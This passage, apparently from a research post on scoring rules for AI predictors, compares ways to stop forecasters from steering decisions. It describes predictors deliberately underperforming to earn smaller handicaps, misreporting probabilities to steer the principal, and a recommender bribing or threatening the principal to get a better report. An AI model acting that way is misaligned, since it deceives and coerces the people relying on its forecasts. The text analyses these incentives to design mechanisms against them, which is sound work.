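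A separate handicap for each action, equal to the score gap on that action, would remove the incentive. But the developer can't calculate the gap without the true probability, which is what the predictors are supposed to provide. Past results give estimates only for actions the principal has taken, and a strong predictor could deliberately do badly at first to earn a smaller handicap. Even if the predictor is honest, the estimates will contain errors. If the developer set the handicap on action 2 at 0.4, the stronger predictor would still gain 0.111 on that action.

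The developer might instead estimate the gap from the two reports. Under the Brier score, honest reports p₁ and p₂ imply a gap of (p₁ − p₂)². After subtracting this, the stronger predictor's expected score is

(p₂ − q)² − (p₁ − q)² − (p₁ − p₂)².

This expression is zero for an honest report on any action, but it is largest when p₁ lies halfway between the truth and the rival's report, where it equals half the original gap. On action 2, the stronger predictor would therefore report 30% instead of 50% and earn 0.08. The handicap would penalize it for disagreeing with its rival, and it would still prefer action 2, because reporting the midpoint on action 1 earns only 0.001.

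### Letting one recommend and the other forecast

Under Oesterheld's proposal, described earlier, one predictor recommends an action and is rewarded based on the result, while the other only forecasts what will follow. Both can be honest no matter how unequal they are, but the stronger one should make the recommendation because the decision depends only on that recommendation.

The principal must follow the recommendation whatever the forecast is. If a hospital cancelled surgery whenever the forecast was poor, the forecaster could influence which outcome it had to predict, and it would again have a lone predictor's incentive to steer. So the hospital can use the forecast to prepare for the result, but not to overrule the recommendation.

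Oesterheld asked what advantage zero-sum scoring had over this arrangement. Hudson replied that zero-sum scoring doesn't require the principal to specify a utility function, a numerical measure of how good each outcome is. Hudson argued that anyone who could specify one correctly could simply train an AI to maximise it.

Oesterheld answered that the principal only has to judge the one outcome that occurs. Zero-sum scoring instead requires comparing probabilities for every outcome of every action, which could be much harder. Oesterheld also worried that predictors would look for actions whose forecasts appeal to humans, whether or not the actions are good. Hudson thought that letting a human choose after seeing the forecasts was safer than letting a utility function decide. Oesterheld thought a human could choose under either approach, because a predictor rewarded for results could also supply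 full forecasts.

Oesterheld did concede one clear advantage of zero-sum scoring, but considered it minor. Zero-sum scoring also works for principals who don't maximise expected utility, such as someone who rejects any action with more than a 1% chance of disaster, whatever its benefits. This point came out of a discussion with Johannes Treutlein, a co-author of the early work on the method.

A more serious problem, which Hudson raised later, is that the recommender could bribe or threaten the principal into giving a more favourable report, and so receive a higher payment. The proposal is therefore best suited to results that the principal can measure soon and that the recommender can't tamper with. Survival after surgery might qualify, but the effects of an economic policy over 20 years would not, because the payment would have to rely on an early and possibly misleading indicator.

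### Choosing actions at random

Chen and colleagues' method of giving every action some chance of being taken makes the rival's skill irrelevant, because the principal divides each score by the chance of the action taken. If P(a) is the probability of taking action a, and s(a) is the predictor's expected score on it, the overall expected score is the sum over all actions of

P(a) × s(a)/P(a) = s(a).

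The probabilities cancel, so a predictor can't raise its score by changing the decision. It does best by forecasting every action honestly, and the principal needs only one predictor. If there are two predictors, the weaker one's errors add the same amount to its rival's expected score whatever the principal does.

Suppose the principal in the two-action example takes the action that looks best 99% of the time and the other action 1% of the time. A lone predictor could steer the principal toward action 2 by reporting 40% for action 1, but this would lower its expected log score by 0.335 and gain it nothing. The randomisation lowers the principal's overall chance of success only slightly, from 80% to 79.7%.

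Choosing actions at random is much more harmful when some of them are catastrophic. Hudson objects that people often can't commit to taking such an action at random, and that they may not know the exact probability of each choice. If the principal made the probability tiny, say one in a million, a developer would need about a million training cases to test the forecast for that action once, and that single score would then count a million times as much.

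The principal can avoid these risks by removing unacceptable actions from the list before asking for forecasts. Removing them based on the forecasts would bring back the incentive to steer. Under a zero-sum version of the score, for example, the stronger predictor could gain up to 0.511 by making action 2 look acceptable so that it stays on the list.

### Is an unequal pair better than a single predictor?

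The following table compares the six remedies.

| Remedy | What it needs | What it fixes | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of one model | Copies that don't act as one | Gaps in both information and capability | Shared blind spots |
| Training together | Similar starting levels, and outcomes to learn from | Gaps on actions the principal takes often | Harm while the weaker model learns; up to twice the training cost |
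| Same evidence | Evidence the principal can share | Information gaps | Capability gaps remain |
| Handicap for each action | The size of every gap | The incentive to steer, if the estimates are exact | The principal can't know the gaps in advance |
| One recommends, the other forecasts | A reliable measure of results | The incentive to exploit a rival's mistakes | The recommender may influence the measure |
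| Random choice with adjusted scores | A commitment to take any listed action | The incentive to steer, even with one predictor | Sometimes taking bad actions; rare but very large scores |

Without any of these remedies, adding a second, weaker predictor can improve or worsen the decision. It helps most when a lone predictor would prefer a bad action because its outcome is easy to predict. In Othman and Sandholm's example, the true chances of success are 50% and 25%, and a lone predictor can steer the principal to the 25% action without lowering its own score. Suppose the principal uses the optimistic rule and adds a weaker rival that reports 45% and 20%. To get the worse action taken, the stronger predictor would have to claim about 46% for it and would finish 0.087 behind its rival in log score. If it reported honestly, it would finish 0.005 ahead, so the principal takes the action with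 the 50% chance.

Adding a weaker rival does harm when the best action is also the easiest to predict and the rival predicts another action's outcome poorly. In the two-action example, this lowers the principal's chance of success from 80% with a lone predictor to 50% with the unequal pair. The optimistic rule also does harm when the rival greatly overrates a bad action, even if neither predictor steers. A principal should therefore prefer an unequal pair only if it has good evidence that the weaker predictor's errors are small on all the actions being considered, and if that predictor doesn't just copy the stronger one.

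When such evidence is missing, two copies of the stronger model are usually a safer pair. The principal can still use a different model to look for the copies' shared blind spots, as long as its forecasts don't affect the copies' scores. The copies would then have no gap to exploit, even if the other model made mistakes.
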